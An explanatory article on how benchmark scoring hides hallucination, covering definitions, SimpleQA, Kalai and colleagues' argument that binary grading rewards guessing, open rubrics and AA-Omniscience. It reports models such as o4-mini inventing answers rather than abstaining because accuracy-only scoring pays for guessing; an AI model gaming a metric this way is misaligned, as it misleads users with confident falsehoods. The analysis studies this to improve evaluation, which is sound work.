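# How weak and biased benchmarks hide hallucination and other model failures

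## What a benchmark score measures and what it leaves out

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI models. For large language models, the text-producing systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, the tasks are mostly questions with known answers, and the result is usually a single percentage. That percentage depends on the model, but also on which questions the designers picked, how they marked the answers and how they turned the marks into a score. A model that invents facts can therefore score well if the questions never lead it to invent any or the marking does not penalise it for doing so.

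*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark as a task and a metric that together stand in for a "phenomenon", the ability people want to measure. In GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer the problems, and the metric is an exact match with the stored answer, so the benchmark does not measure the reasoning directly.

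### Hallucination and its disputed boundary

A hallucination is a plausible but false or unsupported statement that a model presents as true. Alansari and Luqman (2025), in *Large Language Models Hallucination*, give the example of a model that names "Sarah Collins in 2022" as the first person to travel to Mars.

*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces the term "hallucination" to machine translation, where it meant a translation unrelated to the source text. Summarization researchers then applied it to any passage that the source document does not support, even a true one. As models became more capable, people began using the term more broadly for fluent text that is wrong about the world.

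Two standards from this history are still in use. Factuality is agreement with the facts of the world, and faithfulness is agreement with a source that the user supplied. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) gives the example of an article reporting that the US drug regulator approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019. A summary of it that says the regulator rejected the vaccine is unfaithful. Unfaithful summaries are usually also false, but not always. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a hallucination benchmark from Meta, gives the example of a document that places the 2024 Summer Olympics on Mars. If a model is asked where the games took place according to the document and answers "Paris", its answer is factual but unfaithful.

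Bang and colleagues would remove factuality from the definition of hallucination. Suppose a model's training data ends in September 2023 and it names Tokyo as the site of the latest Summer Olympics. They would call the model out of date but would not call its answer a hallucination, because the answer agrees with its training data. They draw this distinction because abstention, or declining to answer, prevents invention but adds no knowledge, whereas new documents can supply missing facts. Still, a user who believes the answer about Tokyo ends up with a false belief. The wider definition, which includes factuality, is also easier for outsiders to apply, since they can seldom check an answer against a model's training data. Bang and colleagues themselves use Wikipedia as a substitute, assuming that most advanced models have trained on it.

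Vague answers cause problems under either definition. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap*, asked ChatGPT when a man named Mark Bils was born and got three different days in 1958. The year alone would have been correct, but standard tests store answers at one level of detail, usually the finest, so a grader who follows them would mark it wrong. Yona and colleagues proposed storing answers at several levels of detail, counting a match at any level as accurate, and scoring informativeness separately, with less weight for each coarser level. They also tested a method that samples several answers and returns what they have in common. It raised accuracy by nearly 20 points on average under the new scoring.

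There is still no standard way to grade an answer that is more or less specific than the reference. *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence* (2026) accepts a year where the reference has a full date, but marks an answer wrong if it is more specific than the reference, because nobody can verify the extra detail. According to *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026), other tests instruct human and model graders to favour the more specific output. If graders accept vague answers, a model can raise its factuality score by saying less. In *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025), models that had undergone one kind of factuality training gave vaguer answers overall than the baseline. Some claims are too vague to mark at all. In a hand check for *VeriFastScore* (2025), roughly 10% of the claims taken from long answers lacked a name, a date or some other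 detail that a checker would need.

Answers can also be partly true. Liu and colleagues describe a hypothetical summary that gets a company's revenue right, says the company beat expectations when it missed them, and attributes praise to a chief executive who gave none. Under their definition, a single false claim makes the whole output a hallucination. A grader who counts claims would record one true claim and two false ones.

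Researchers disagree most clearly about how to score hedged answers. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) counts "I don't know, but it usually depends on X" as a claim, which is unsupported if the source does not cover the point. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) classes answers of the form "I don't know but ..." as expressed uncertainty, which its definition of hallucination excludes. An unsupported reply of this kind would therefore raise the error rate under the first paper's rules but not under the second's. Kim and colleagues also audited papers with "hallucination" in the title from five major conferences and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of 24 first authors who answered a survey, 23 wanted to distinguish hallucination from expressed uncertainty, but only four said their own work had done so.

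Such boundary cases are common enough to change rankings. For *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) collected examples from 14 fact-checking benchmarks, each pairing a document with a statement that the document either supports or does not. They discarded about 42% of the examples because the statement, read alone, was ambiguous or impossible to verify. Among the 1,749 that remained, they still found at least 159 ambiguous items (9.1%) and 117 mislabelled ones (6.7%). When they removed the ambiguous items and corrected the labels, MiniCheck, a specialised checking model, dropped from second place to fifth.

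### Five choices behind every score

The designers of a benchmark choose its questions from a much larger pool. If they leave out the situations in which a model fails, the test will not reveal the failure. Of the 445 benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 12.3% drew only on readily accessible datasets. They give the example of a mathematics test built from an exam that forbids calculators. The examiners chose numbers that are easy to handle on paper, so the score does not predict how a model will do with larger ones.

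The score also depends on the prompt, meaning the instructions and material the model receives, and on any tools it is given, such as a calculator or a search engine. In the same review, 21.1% of benchmarks required a structured output format, which can lower the score of a model that has the right answer. Prompts and tools can also raise the score. A test that supplies a search tool, or tells the model to admit doubt, can hide fabrications that appear when an ordinary user asks the same question without either.

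A benchmark also needs a rule for what counts as correct. Of the reviewed benchmarks, 81.3% used exact matching at least in part, and 17.1% made some use of a model judge, a language model that grades another model's output. Many tests use binary grading, which gives one point for a correct response and none for anything else. An invented answer therefore scores the same as "I don't know", and guessing is the best policy for a high score.

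The designers then average the marks, and a good average can hide a group of questions on which the model does badly. *Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026) tested five models with freely downloadable weights on 142 factual questions. The models got 34.0% of their attempted answers wrong on general questions and 57.4% on specialist ones. The combined figure works out at about 44%, which describes neither group. In its report AI 800-3, NIST, the US standards agency, recommends a statistical model that estimates the difficulty of each question along with overall accuracy.

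A single percentage doesn't show how often the model abstained or how much of its lead over a rival could be due to chance. Only 16.0% of the benchmarks in Bean and colleagues' review came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests. NIST wrote in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a request for comments on draft guidance, that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge". The comment period closed in March 2026.

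### One set of answers, several error rates

On a hypothetical test of 100 questions, Model A gets 50 right and 10 wrong, and abstains on 40. Model B answers every question and gets 55 right and 45 wrong.

| Measure | Calculation | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | right ÷ all questions | 50% | 55% |
| Error share | wrong ÷ all questions | 10% | 45% |
| Errors among attempted answers | wrong ÷ (right + wrong) | 10/60 = 16.7% | 45/100 = 45% |
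| Errors among questions not answered correctly | wrong ÷ (wrong + abstentions) | 10/50 = 20% | 45/45 = 100% |

B's accuracy is five points higher than A's, but with only 100 questions that lead could easily be luck. If we treat the two sets of answers as independent, the standard error of the difference is about seven points. B also gave 35 more false answers than A, a gap of about six standard errors that the accuracy scores don't show.

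Which model is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Suppose a right answer scores one point, an abstention scores zero, and a wrong answer loses *p* points. A then scores 50 − 10*p* and B scores 55 − 45*p*, which are equal when *p* = 1/7. So A is better if a wrong answer does more than a seventh as much harm as a right answer does good.

Researchers have published figures using several of these denominators under the name "hallucination rate", so a reported rate means little unless the reader knows its denominator. Each version leaves something out. A model that answers one easy question correctly and abstains on the other 99 has no errors among its attempted answers. A model with 98 right answers, two wrong ones and no abstentions scores 100% on the measure in the last row, the same as B.

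The problem appears in real data. Sadi and colleagues asked each of their questions twice, once in full and once without a key piece of information, so that a question about Geronimo's tribe became one about the tribe of "this chief". When the information was missing, the error rate among attempted answers rose from 39.1% to 52.0%. But the share of all prompts that ended in a wrong answer fell from 38.5% to 34.5%, because the models answered only 66.3% of the prompts, down from 98.3%, and mostly asked for clarification on the rest.

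Those figures reflect a correction the team made before the final analysis, when it relabelled 247 of 1,420 replies. Both graders had been marking requests for clarification as errors, against their own rubric. They had still agreed on 92.5% of the answers that both marked for correctness, so agreement between graders does not prove that they are applying the right rule.

### Ways for a good score to mislead

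A pupil who drills last year's exam papers may do well on those papers and badly on a fresh one. This is overfitting, which means doing better on a particular test than on new tasks of the same kind. It can happen even when no test questions have leaked and nobody intends to cheat. Bean and colleagues point out that when many teams work to improve on one popular benchmark, the techniques that survive are the ones that suit that benchmark.

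Contamination occurs when test questions or answers appear in a model's training data or in material the model can look up during the test. Developers train models on huge collections of public web text, and public benchmarks are part of the web, so contamination can happen even when developers try to avoid it.

A shortcut is a surface feature of the test items that lets a model predict the right answer without the ability being tested. For example, a pupil might notice that the longest option in a multiple-choice quiz is usually correct. Unlike contamination, a shortcut works even on questions that were not in the model's training data.

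A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that it no longer separates them, though they may still differ a lot on harder material. In the same way, a times-table quiz wouldn't separate a class of engineers, because they would all get full marks.

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Similarly, a weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days when she forecasts a 70% chance of rain. A calibrated model that also expressed its confidence would let users see which answers to check. Sadi and colleagues looked for that signal in the models' unprompted wording and found little of it. Three quarters of the wrong answers contained no hedge such as "I think" or "might". Hedged answers were wrong more often (64.0%), but 40.2% of unhedged answers were wrong too.

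All these problems concern construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it claims to measure. A written exam on the rules of the road has low construct validity as a test of driving ability, however carefully examiners mark it. In Bean and colleagues' review, 53.4% of the articles offered some evidence that their benchmark measured what it claimed to.

### How scores shape the models

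Benchmark results matter partly because developers act on them. Bean and colleagues note that benchmarks help determine which changes to a model count as improvements and where research goes next.

Suppose models A and B from the example above are two candidates that a developer trained on different mixtures of data. A developer who selects by accuracy keeps B, uses its data in the next round of training, makes its training method the default, and releases it to the public. After several rounds of such choices, the developer has selected for guessing, though nobody set out to build a system that gives 45 false answers in 100. Bang and colleagues cite Goodhart's law for the general danger that people optimise for a measure at the expense of what it was supposed to measure.

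Seo and colleagues point out that researchers use fact verifiers, models that check whether a source supports a claim, both to score factuality benchmarks and as reward models. A reward model rates another model's outputs during training, and the training favours outputs with high ratings. When the same verifier is used for both, a type of false claim that it regularly passes will earn reward in training and go unnoticed in the benchmark.

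## SimpleQA: scoring that rewards guessing

A developer who picks models by accuracy will tend to choose ones that guess. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this has happened across the industry and helps explain why hallucinations persist despite the many techniques for reducing them. Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI. They released the preprint in September 2025, and *Nature* published a revised version in April 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

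They claim that accuracy both hides hallucination and helps cause it. The first claim follows from arithmetic alone, but the second needs evidence about how training and selection change models, and there is much less of that.

### Why guessing always pays under binary grading

If a model has a probability *c* of answering a question correctly, then under binary grading it scores *c* points on average by answering and zero by abstaining. Answering is therefore better whenever *c* is above zero. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a post that accompanied the preprint, uses the example of guessing a stranger's birthday. A random date has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, while "I don't know" always scores zero.

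Kalai and colleagues prove more generally that abstaining is never the best response if the grader accepts at least one of a finite list of possible answers, whatever the test-taker believes about which ones it accepts. The proof doesn't depend on how the model works, so it also covers models that can search the web. When a search finds nothing useful, guessing still has a higher expected score than abstaining.

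Now suppose that each wrong answer costs *L* points. The expected score for answering is

*c* − (1 − *c*) × *L*

Abstaining scores zero, so answering is better when this expression is positive. That happens when *c*(1 + *L*) is greater than *L*, or in other words when *c* is above the threshold

*t* = *L* / (1 + *L*)

With no penalty the threshold is zero and every guess pays. A penalty of 1 puts the threshold at 50%, a penalty of 3 at 75%, and a penalty of 9 at 90%. (The preprint pairs the 75% threshold with a penalty of 2, which is a slip; the *Nature* version has 3.)

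Testers can create the same incentive without negative marks by giving 1 point for a right answer, *t* points for an abstention and 0 for an error. Adding *L* to each penalised score and dividing by 1 + *L* gives these values. Kalai and colleagues mostly used this version in their experiments because the rule is easier to understand. If abstaining earns 75% credit, a model should answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right.

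Error penalties are an old idea. Several Indian entrance exams use them, as did earlier versions of the American SAT. Among AI tests, Anthropic's "net score" subtracts one point for each wrong answer, and the Omniscience Index also penalizes errors. Kalai and colleagues add the open rubric, which means including the scoring for errors and abstentions in the question itself. If the penalty is hidden, no single model can be best at every penalty, since a model that guesses often wins when the penalty is low and one that abstains often wins when it is high. Developers would then argue about which penalty is fair. If the penalty is included in the question, one model can adapt to all of them, and even an arbitrary penalty gives it a fair test.

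They would also add open rubrics to the popular tests that developers already care about. Separate hallucination tests exist, but leaderboards seldom include them, and a model that does well on one may still score worse on dozens of tests that give no credit for expressing doubt.

### Two OpenAI models on SimpleQA

*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions built at OpenAI, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010. Human trainers wrote questions with a single, indisputable answer that would not change over time. A second trainer answered each question independently, and the team kept it only if the two answers matched. To make the test hard, the team also required at least one of four responses from OpenAI's models to be wrong.

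A model judge marks each SimpleQA response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. The benchmark therefore records how often a model answers wrongly, but developers who report only accuracy leave this out. Wei and colleagues wanted a model to answer as many questions as it could while skipping those it was unsure of. In their 2024 results, GPT-4o answered more questions correctly than Claude 3.5 Sonnet (38.2% against 28.9%), but it also answered more wrongly (60.8% against 36.1%).

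For the *Nature* article, Kalai and colleagues ran the test on two later OpenAI models, GPT-5-mini and the older o4-mini. The scores in the table are points per 100 questions, calculated from the percentages above them.

| | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini | Abstaining on everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 16.0% | 20.6% | 0% |
| Wrong | 20.8% | 76.8% | 0% |
| Unanswered | 63.2% | 2.6% | 100% |
| Score at *L* = 0 | 16.0 | 20.6 | 0 |
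| Score at *L* = 1 | −4.8 | −56.2 | 0 |
| Score at *L* = 3 | −46.4 | −209.8 | 0 |

o4-mini's accuracy is 4.6 percentage points higher than GPT-5-mini's. It gave about 200 more right answers but about 2,400 more wrong ones, or twelve extra errors for each extra right answer. GPT-5-mini scores higher if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about 8% of the credit for a right one.

At *L* = 1 and *L* = 3, a model that refused to answer anything would outscore both models. Even GPT-5-mini was right on only 43.5% of the questions it attempted, below the 50% needed to break even at a penalty of 1. Wei and colleagues deliberately chose questions that OpenAI's models found hard, so these scores don't mean the models are useless in general. But GPT-5-mini, the more cautious of the two, was still not cautious enough for a user who thinks an error does as much harm as a right answer does good.

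OpenAI's post gives different figures for what is nominally the same comparison. A GPT-5 model listed as "gpt-5-thinking-mini" got 22% right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 52%, while o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, and abstained on 1%. The gap in accuracy is smaller in the post than in the *Nature* run, but the pattern is the same. The *Nature* run used default settings on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to models from many companies.

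The team then repeated the test with an open rubric that set no penalty for errors, so the models' best strategy was always to guess. GPT-5-mini's accuracy rose to 21.8%, compared with 20.2% for o4-mini, a small but statistically significant difference. o4-mini's lead on the ordinary test therefore came from guessing more often, and GPT-5-mini gave slightly more right answers when both models guessed.

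When told to guess in the same run, GPT-5-mini left 1.5% of questions unanswered, down from 63.2%, and its accuracy rose by 5.8 points. If its results on the questions it had already answered stayed about the same, only around 9% of the new answers were right, which suggests it had mostly abstained on questions it would have got wrong.

### The F-score and the limits of SimpleQA itself

Wei and colleagues intended SimpleQA's main score to be the F-score rather than accuracy. The F-score is the harmonic mean of accuracy and the share of attempted questions answered correctly. If *r* is accuracy, the share of all questions answered correctly, and *a* is the share attempted, the F-score is 2*r* / (1 + *a*). GPT-5-mini has a higher F-score than o4-mini, 23.4 to 20.9.

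The F-score still rewards a good deal of guessing. On a long test, answering one more question raises it whenever the chance of being right is more than half the current F-score. For GPT-5-mini, that means any guess with more than about a 12% chance of being right, and the threshold is lower for weaker models. In the original SimpleQA paper, Wei and colleagues acknowledged a loophole of this kind, thanked Kalai for pointing it out, and proposed closing it with a fixed penalty for wrong answers.

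*SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025), a revision by researchers at Google, kept the F-score but cut the test to 1,000 questions. Many of the original questions were near-duplicates, including 119 that asked when various Colombian municipalities were founded. Others had wrong or disputed reference answers. Wei and colleagues had estimated that about 3% of the questions had such faults.

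The revision also shows how much a model's score can depend on a benchmark's scoring rules and choice of questions. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had nearly the same F-score on both versions, 55.1 on the original and 55.6 on the new one. But when Haas and colleagues began accepting a range of values for numerical answers, its score rose from 56.5 to 58.4 on the same questions. They then removed 73 questions that leading models all answered correctly, to leave room for improvement, and the score fell to 55.6.

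A test that penalises errors needs a more reliable grader than one that only counts right answers. Haas and colleagues ran the original model judge ten times on each response and read the responses whose grades varied most. One question was how many years a character in the television series *Severance* had worked in his department. The response was that the series gives no exact number but that he had been there a long time. The reference answer is seven years. A grader could mark that response wrong, because it denies that the series gives the number, or treat it as an abstention. Accuracy is the same either way, but with a penalty of 3, marking the response wrong gives a score three points lower than treating it as an abstention.

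### Where the errors begin

Kalai and colleagues trace the origin of hallucinations to pretraining rather than scoring. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text. The researchers' proof links the task of writing valid statements to that of recognising them.

Imagine a pile of statements, half of them valid ones from the training data and half of them plausible errors picked at random. The task is to label each one as valid or not. Any language model can do this: it labels a statement valid if it gives that statement a probability above a cutoff, which Kalai and colleagues set at 1 divided by the number of possible errors. They then prove that

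error rate of the model's own text ≥ 2 × (share of labels that are wrong) − |V| / |E| − δ

Here |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements, and δ is the difference between how often the model and its training data produce statements above the cutoff. Most facts have far more wrong answers than right ones, so |V| / |E| is small, and ordinary pretraining pushes δ towards zero. A model that would be bad at labelling statements as valid or erroneous must therefore also write errors. Models rarely misspell words because spelling follows patterns they can learn, but they can't work out a birthday they have never seen because birthdays follow no pattern.

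*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* derives a more concrete bound for arbitrary facts like birthdays. A pretrained model's hallucination rate should be at least roughly the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. That share estimates, by a method that goes back to Alan Turing, how often a new question will be about a fact that the training data never contained. The bound is about these unseen facts, not about models forgetting facts they have seen only once. The proof, in the paper's supplement, treats the answers to questions about unseen facts as if they were drawn at random after training, so nothing the model learned could help it predict them.

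The full bound subtracts correction terms that are not always small. With 20% one-off birthdays and δ at zero, it guarantees an error rate of at least about 8% for a million training examples and about 19% for a billion.

The result also applies only to models straight after pretraining, before developers train them to be helpful and truthful. Kalai and colleagues point out that a system with a fixed table of answers and a calculator would never hallucinate if it said "I don't know" to everything else. One-off facts also can't explain invented citations, one of the best-known kinds of hallucination, because people mention most publications many times. Kalai and colleagues suggest that models invent citations because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

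### Ten influential tests, and one that measures calibration

If later training is supposed to reduce these errors, it matters what developers aim for. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten tests from four prominent leaderboards as they stood in June 2025. Nine used binary grading and gave no credit for "I don't know". Those nine include GPQA and MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice exams), SWE-bench (in which models try to fix bugs in real software), and Humanity's Last Exam (a set of 2,500 expert-level questions).

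The exception was WildBench, in which a model judge rates replies to real user requests from 1 to 10. Even there, an honest abstention may score lower than an answer with hallucinations, because the judge's instructions assign a 3 or 4 to a reply that doesn't help the user and a 5 or 6 to a "fair" reply that has problems such as factual errors or hallucinations.

The ten hand-picked tests are not a representative sample, and two of the leaderboards shared three of them. Some tests outside the ten give credit for expressing uncertainty. For example, one well-known test for social bias includes questions whose correct answer is that nobody can tell. The argument is about the scores that get the most attention, and the survey is good evidence about those, but not about testing as a whole.

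Humanity's Last Exam also asks models how confident they are and reports, alongside accuracy, a calibration error, which measures the gap between stated confidence and actual results. For most models it was above 70%. The paper suggests that this error gives some indication of hallucination, but Kalai and colleagues object with two extreme cases. The calibration error would be zero for a model that answered every question wrongly with 0% confidence, and 100% for a model that never hallucinated and answered every question correctly, but also with 0% confidence.

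The case of the model that is always right holds under any definition of hallucination. The other case depends on counting a wrong answer as a hallucination even when the model says it is probably wrong. Kim and colleagues would not count it, because their definition excludes expressed uncertainty. Kalai and colleagues reply in effect that some users ignore warnings, so in many applications it would be better to withhold an answer that has almost no chance of being right.

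Kalai and colleagues propose behavioural calibration as an alternative to asking a model for its confidence as a percentage. A tester states several thresholds and checks whether, at each one, the model answers only when its chance of being right exceeds that threshold.

### A hallucination check that accuracy penalises

Kalai and colleagues also tested whether the choice of score would affect a developer's decision to adopt a simple check for hallucinations. In this check, the model answers a SimpleQA question twice, independently, and the same model then judges whether the two answers agree. If they do, it returns the first answer. Otherwise, it abstains.

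In February 2026, they tried this on four models from 2025. Each cell in the table gives the average score per question, first without the check and then with it. In a "closed" test, the model isn't told how it will be scored.

| Model | Closed, *L* = 0 (accuracy) | Closed, *L* = 1 | Open rubric, *L* = 0 | Open rubric, *L* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
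| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The check lowers all four models' accuracy but removes many errors. For GPT-5, the error share (accuracy minus the *L* = 1 score) falls from about 44% of questions to about 14%, while accuracy falls by seven points. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the check. With open rubrics, it improves every model's score at both penalties, and Kalai and colleagues found the same at penalties of 3 and 9.

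The table gives less support to open rubrics in particular than it may seem to. The check already helps in the second column, where the testers penalise errors without telling the model, so the penalty alone is enough for the check to improve the score. At *L* = 0 with an open rubric, abstaining would be pointless, so the team had the model pick the better of its two answers instead. The gains of one or two points in that column come from choosing between two attempts and don't show whether abstaining helps.

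Open rubrics have a separate effect, which appears in the scores without the check. At *L* = 1, stating the rule raised Grok 4's score from 0.02 to 0.22 and GPT-5's from 0.05 to 0.18. Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy rose from 0.37 to 0.46 when instructed to guess, so part of its low score on the ordinary test was due to caution. In all cases but one, the models abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but they still did not abstain enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four had negative scores without the check and would have done better by abstaining on every question.

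### Can a model tell when it doesn't know?

The proposal assumes that a model has some way to tell a likely answer from an unlikely one. Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) deny this in *Incentives or Ontology*. They argue that a transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, only continues text in a way that fits the patterns it has learned. A low probability for the next word means that similar text was rare in training, not that the model recognises it lacks a fact. When a model outputs "I don't know", it is producing another learned phrase in a context that resembles earlier uses of that phrase. They argue that rewards can make the phrase more common but can't give the model a way to tell when to use it.

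Their remedy is an external checker, the Licensing Oracle, which compares each proposed answer with a structured database and makes the model abstain if the database doesn't support it. They tested it on questions about US rivers and philosophers, and no false answers got through.

That result doesn't settle the argument about incentives. A system that lets through only answers confirmed by a correct database will give no false answers, regardless of the model behind it, but it will also have to refuse every question the database doesn't cover. The experiment shows that external checking works on two small, well-organised subjects, but not how far a model could improve without it.

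Evidence from SimpleQA counts against the claim that models have no usable signal of whether their answers are right. When Wei and colleagues asked models the same question 100 times, the more frequent answers were more likely to be right. The models' stated confidence was also higher for right answers, although they consistently overstated it. GPT-5-mini was right on 43.5% of the questions it chose to answer, against roughly 9% of those it answered only when told to guess. It therefore said "I don't know" mostly on questions it would have got wrong, which reduces errors even if the phrase is only learned.

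A signal can also exist without affecting what a model says. According to *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025), reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, can internally distinguish solvable problems from unsolvable ones but often fail to abstain from the unsolvable ones. This fits the incentive account better than the view that the signal is missing. But Ackermann and Emanuilov have a stronger case when they say that incentives alone won't eliminate hallucination, since nothing in the SimpleQA results suggests that the signal is good enough for that.

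In *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025) argue that hallucination is mathematically inevitable. For any list of models that a computer could generate, they construct a set of correct answers on which every model fails at least once. They also use the halting problem, the task of deciding whether any given program will eventually stop, which no algorithm can solve in every case. These proofs show that no model can answer everything correctly, but they don't show that a model must state a falsehood. They count any output that differs from the correct answer as a hallucination, and in the halting example the model can only answer yes or no. If it could abstain, it could avoid the error. Mohsin and colleagues also list binary grading as one of four sources of hallucination, so their practical position is close to that of Kalai and colleagues.

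### Does accuracy cause hallucination or only hide it?

The SimpleQA results show that accuracy hides hallucination. o4-mini had higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, even though it made nearly three times as many errors.

The causal claim holds only if most prominent tests reward guessing, developers use those tests to decide how to train models and which ones to keep, and those decisions make the models guess more. The survey supports the first condition. For the second, Kalai and colleagues note that OpenAI and Google report results on many of the same tests when they release models. They offer no direct evidence for the third, because they didn't train any models. Their experiment with the consistency check shows that judging models by accuracy gives developers a reason to reject the check, but not that any developer has rejected one for that reason.

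GPT-5-mini is a difficult case for a strong version of the claim. OpenAI released a model that abstained on more than half of SimpleQA and scored lower on accuracy than its predecessor, at a time when accuracy still dominated the leaderboards. So a developer can accept a lower score to get fewer errors. OpenAI's post makes a more careful claim than the preprint's title. It says that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations" but encourage guessing.

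There is some evidence that training can make abstention worse. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested 20 models on *AbstentionBench*, a test from Meta that draws on 20 datasets and includes questions with unknown answers, false premises or missing information. Larger models were hardly better at abstaining than smaller ones. Additional training for reasoning made abstention worse by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science, the subjects that such training concentrates on. Developers often train reasoning by rewarding correct final answers, so the incentive account would predict this result. But comparing models with and without reasoning training can't separate the effect of the reward from the training's other effects. The gap between o4-mini and GPT-5-mini, both reasoning models, also suggests that reasoning training doesn't inevitably make abstention worse.

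Three of the four authors work or have worked at OpenAI, as they declare in *Nature*, while the fourth, Santosh Vempala of Georgia Tech, declares no competing interests. This matters because their account puts much of the responsibility on public tests and leaderboards, though a company chooses its own training rewards and could penalise errors whatever the leaderboards do. Readers don't have to trust them on the derivation or the scores, since anyone can check the arithmetic and the team has published its code. Their explanation of the cause is harder to check, because most of the evidence about why a company trained or released a model in a particular way is inside the company.

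Even if the causal claim is right, open rubrics may not change what ordinary users see. Kalai and colleagues concede that people rarely state a confidence threshold when they ask a question. A model could learn to follow stated penalties perfectly and still guess when the user states none. It would have to work out for itself that inventing a meaning for an acronym does less harm than inventing a weight limit for a lift. Kalai and colleagues suggest that closed tests could measure this ability if testers scored each error by the harm it would do, but they admit that the harms are hard to assess. OpenAI's published guidelines for its models rank a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, but don't specify how much worse a wrong answer is.

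A direct test of the causal claim would train two copies of one pretrained model on the same questions, one copy with binary rewards and the other with penalties for errors. If the copy trained with binary rewards then invented more answers to ordinary questions that mentioned no scoring rule, the difference could be attributed to the reward.

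## AA-Omniscience: what changes when wrong answers cost points

Kalai and colleagues wanted the rankings that developers already watch to penalise errors. In November 2025, two months after their preprint, Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models and publishes the results, released a benchmark that penalises them. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes 6,000 short factual questions on which a model loses as many points for a wrong answer as it gains for a right one.

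### How the test works

The questions cover 42 topics in business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and the natural sciences with engineering and mathematics. Jackson and colleagues chose these fields, which account for 44% of US wages, to test facts people need at work rather than trivia. An agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote the questions from sources such as official documentation, then revised or discarded the faulty ones. For instance, several cases fit the question "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?", so the agent changed it to ask for a Privy Council case decided in 2020. People only had to check the results, so Artificial Analysis can add questions faster than OpenAI's human trainers could for SimpleQA.

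Models answer without a search engine or any other tool. Artificial Analysis defends this in its launch post, *AA-Omniscience* (2025), by pointing out that a model needs some knowledge to search well. If a user asks about "MCP", meaning the Model Context Protocol, a model without that knowledge might search for "Multi Client Persistence". Still, the scores measure how models answer from memory, and a chatbot with web search will make different errors.

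The prompt includes an instruction to give only the answer and a statement that admitting ignorance is better than answering wrongly. It doesn't specify how much better, so it is not quite the open rubric that Kalai and colleagues proposed, and the model has no stated confidence threshold for deciding whether to answer.

A model judge then marks each response as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. For a question about the heating value of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton, the reference answer is 24.8, so "25" is partially correct and "28.0" is incorrect. If a model says it doesn't know but offers two possible names, the judge marks the response as not attempted, even if one name is right. The benchmark therefore doesn't count an openly hedged guess as a hallucination.

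For the launch, Jackson and colleagues used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge because, of the four models they tried, its marks agreed best with human marks. The judge's instructions conflict in at least one place. In one example, "100.2 million" is correct when the reference answer is "100 million", but in another, "28.1 million" is only partially correct when the reference answer is 28, because it gives more detail than the question requires.

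### Three scores from one set of marks

Let *c*, *p*, *i* and *a* be the numbers of correct, partially correct, incorrect and unattempted questions. Jackson and colleagues calculate three scores:

Omniscience Index = 100 × (*c* − *i*) / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)

accuracy = *c* / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)

hallucination rate = *i* / (*p* + *i* + *a*)

The index runs from −100 to 100, and a score of zero means the model gave as many wrong answers as right ones. Partially correct answers and abstentions neither add nor subtract points.

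The hallucination rate counts errors only among the questions that the model did not get right. To find the share of all questions that it got wrong, multiply the rate by the share it did not get right:

error share = hallucination rate × (1 − accuracy)

The index is 100 × (accuracy − error share), so readers can calculate the error share and the index from the accuracy and the hallucination rate.

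### What the launch results showed

Only three of the 36 models scored above zero: Claude 4.1 Opus, with 4.8, followed by GPT-5.1 and Grok 4. Grok 4 and GPT-5 (on its "high" reasoning setting) had the highest accuracy, 39% each, so a ranking by accuracy would have tied them. But Grok 4's hallucination rate was 64% and GPT-5's was 81%, so GPT-5 gave roughly 600 more false answers over the 6,000 questions. Claude 4.1 Opus was three percentage points less accurate than either but came first because it gave fewer wrong answers.

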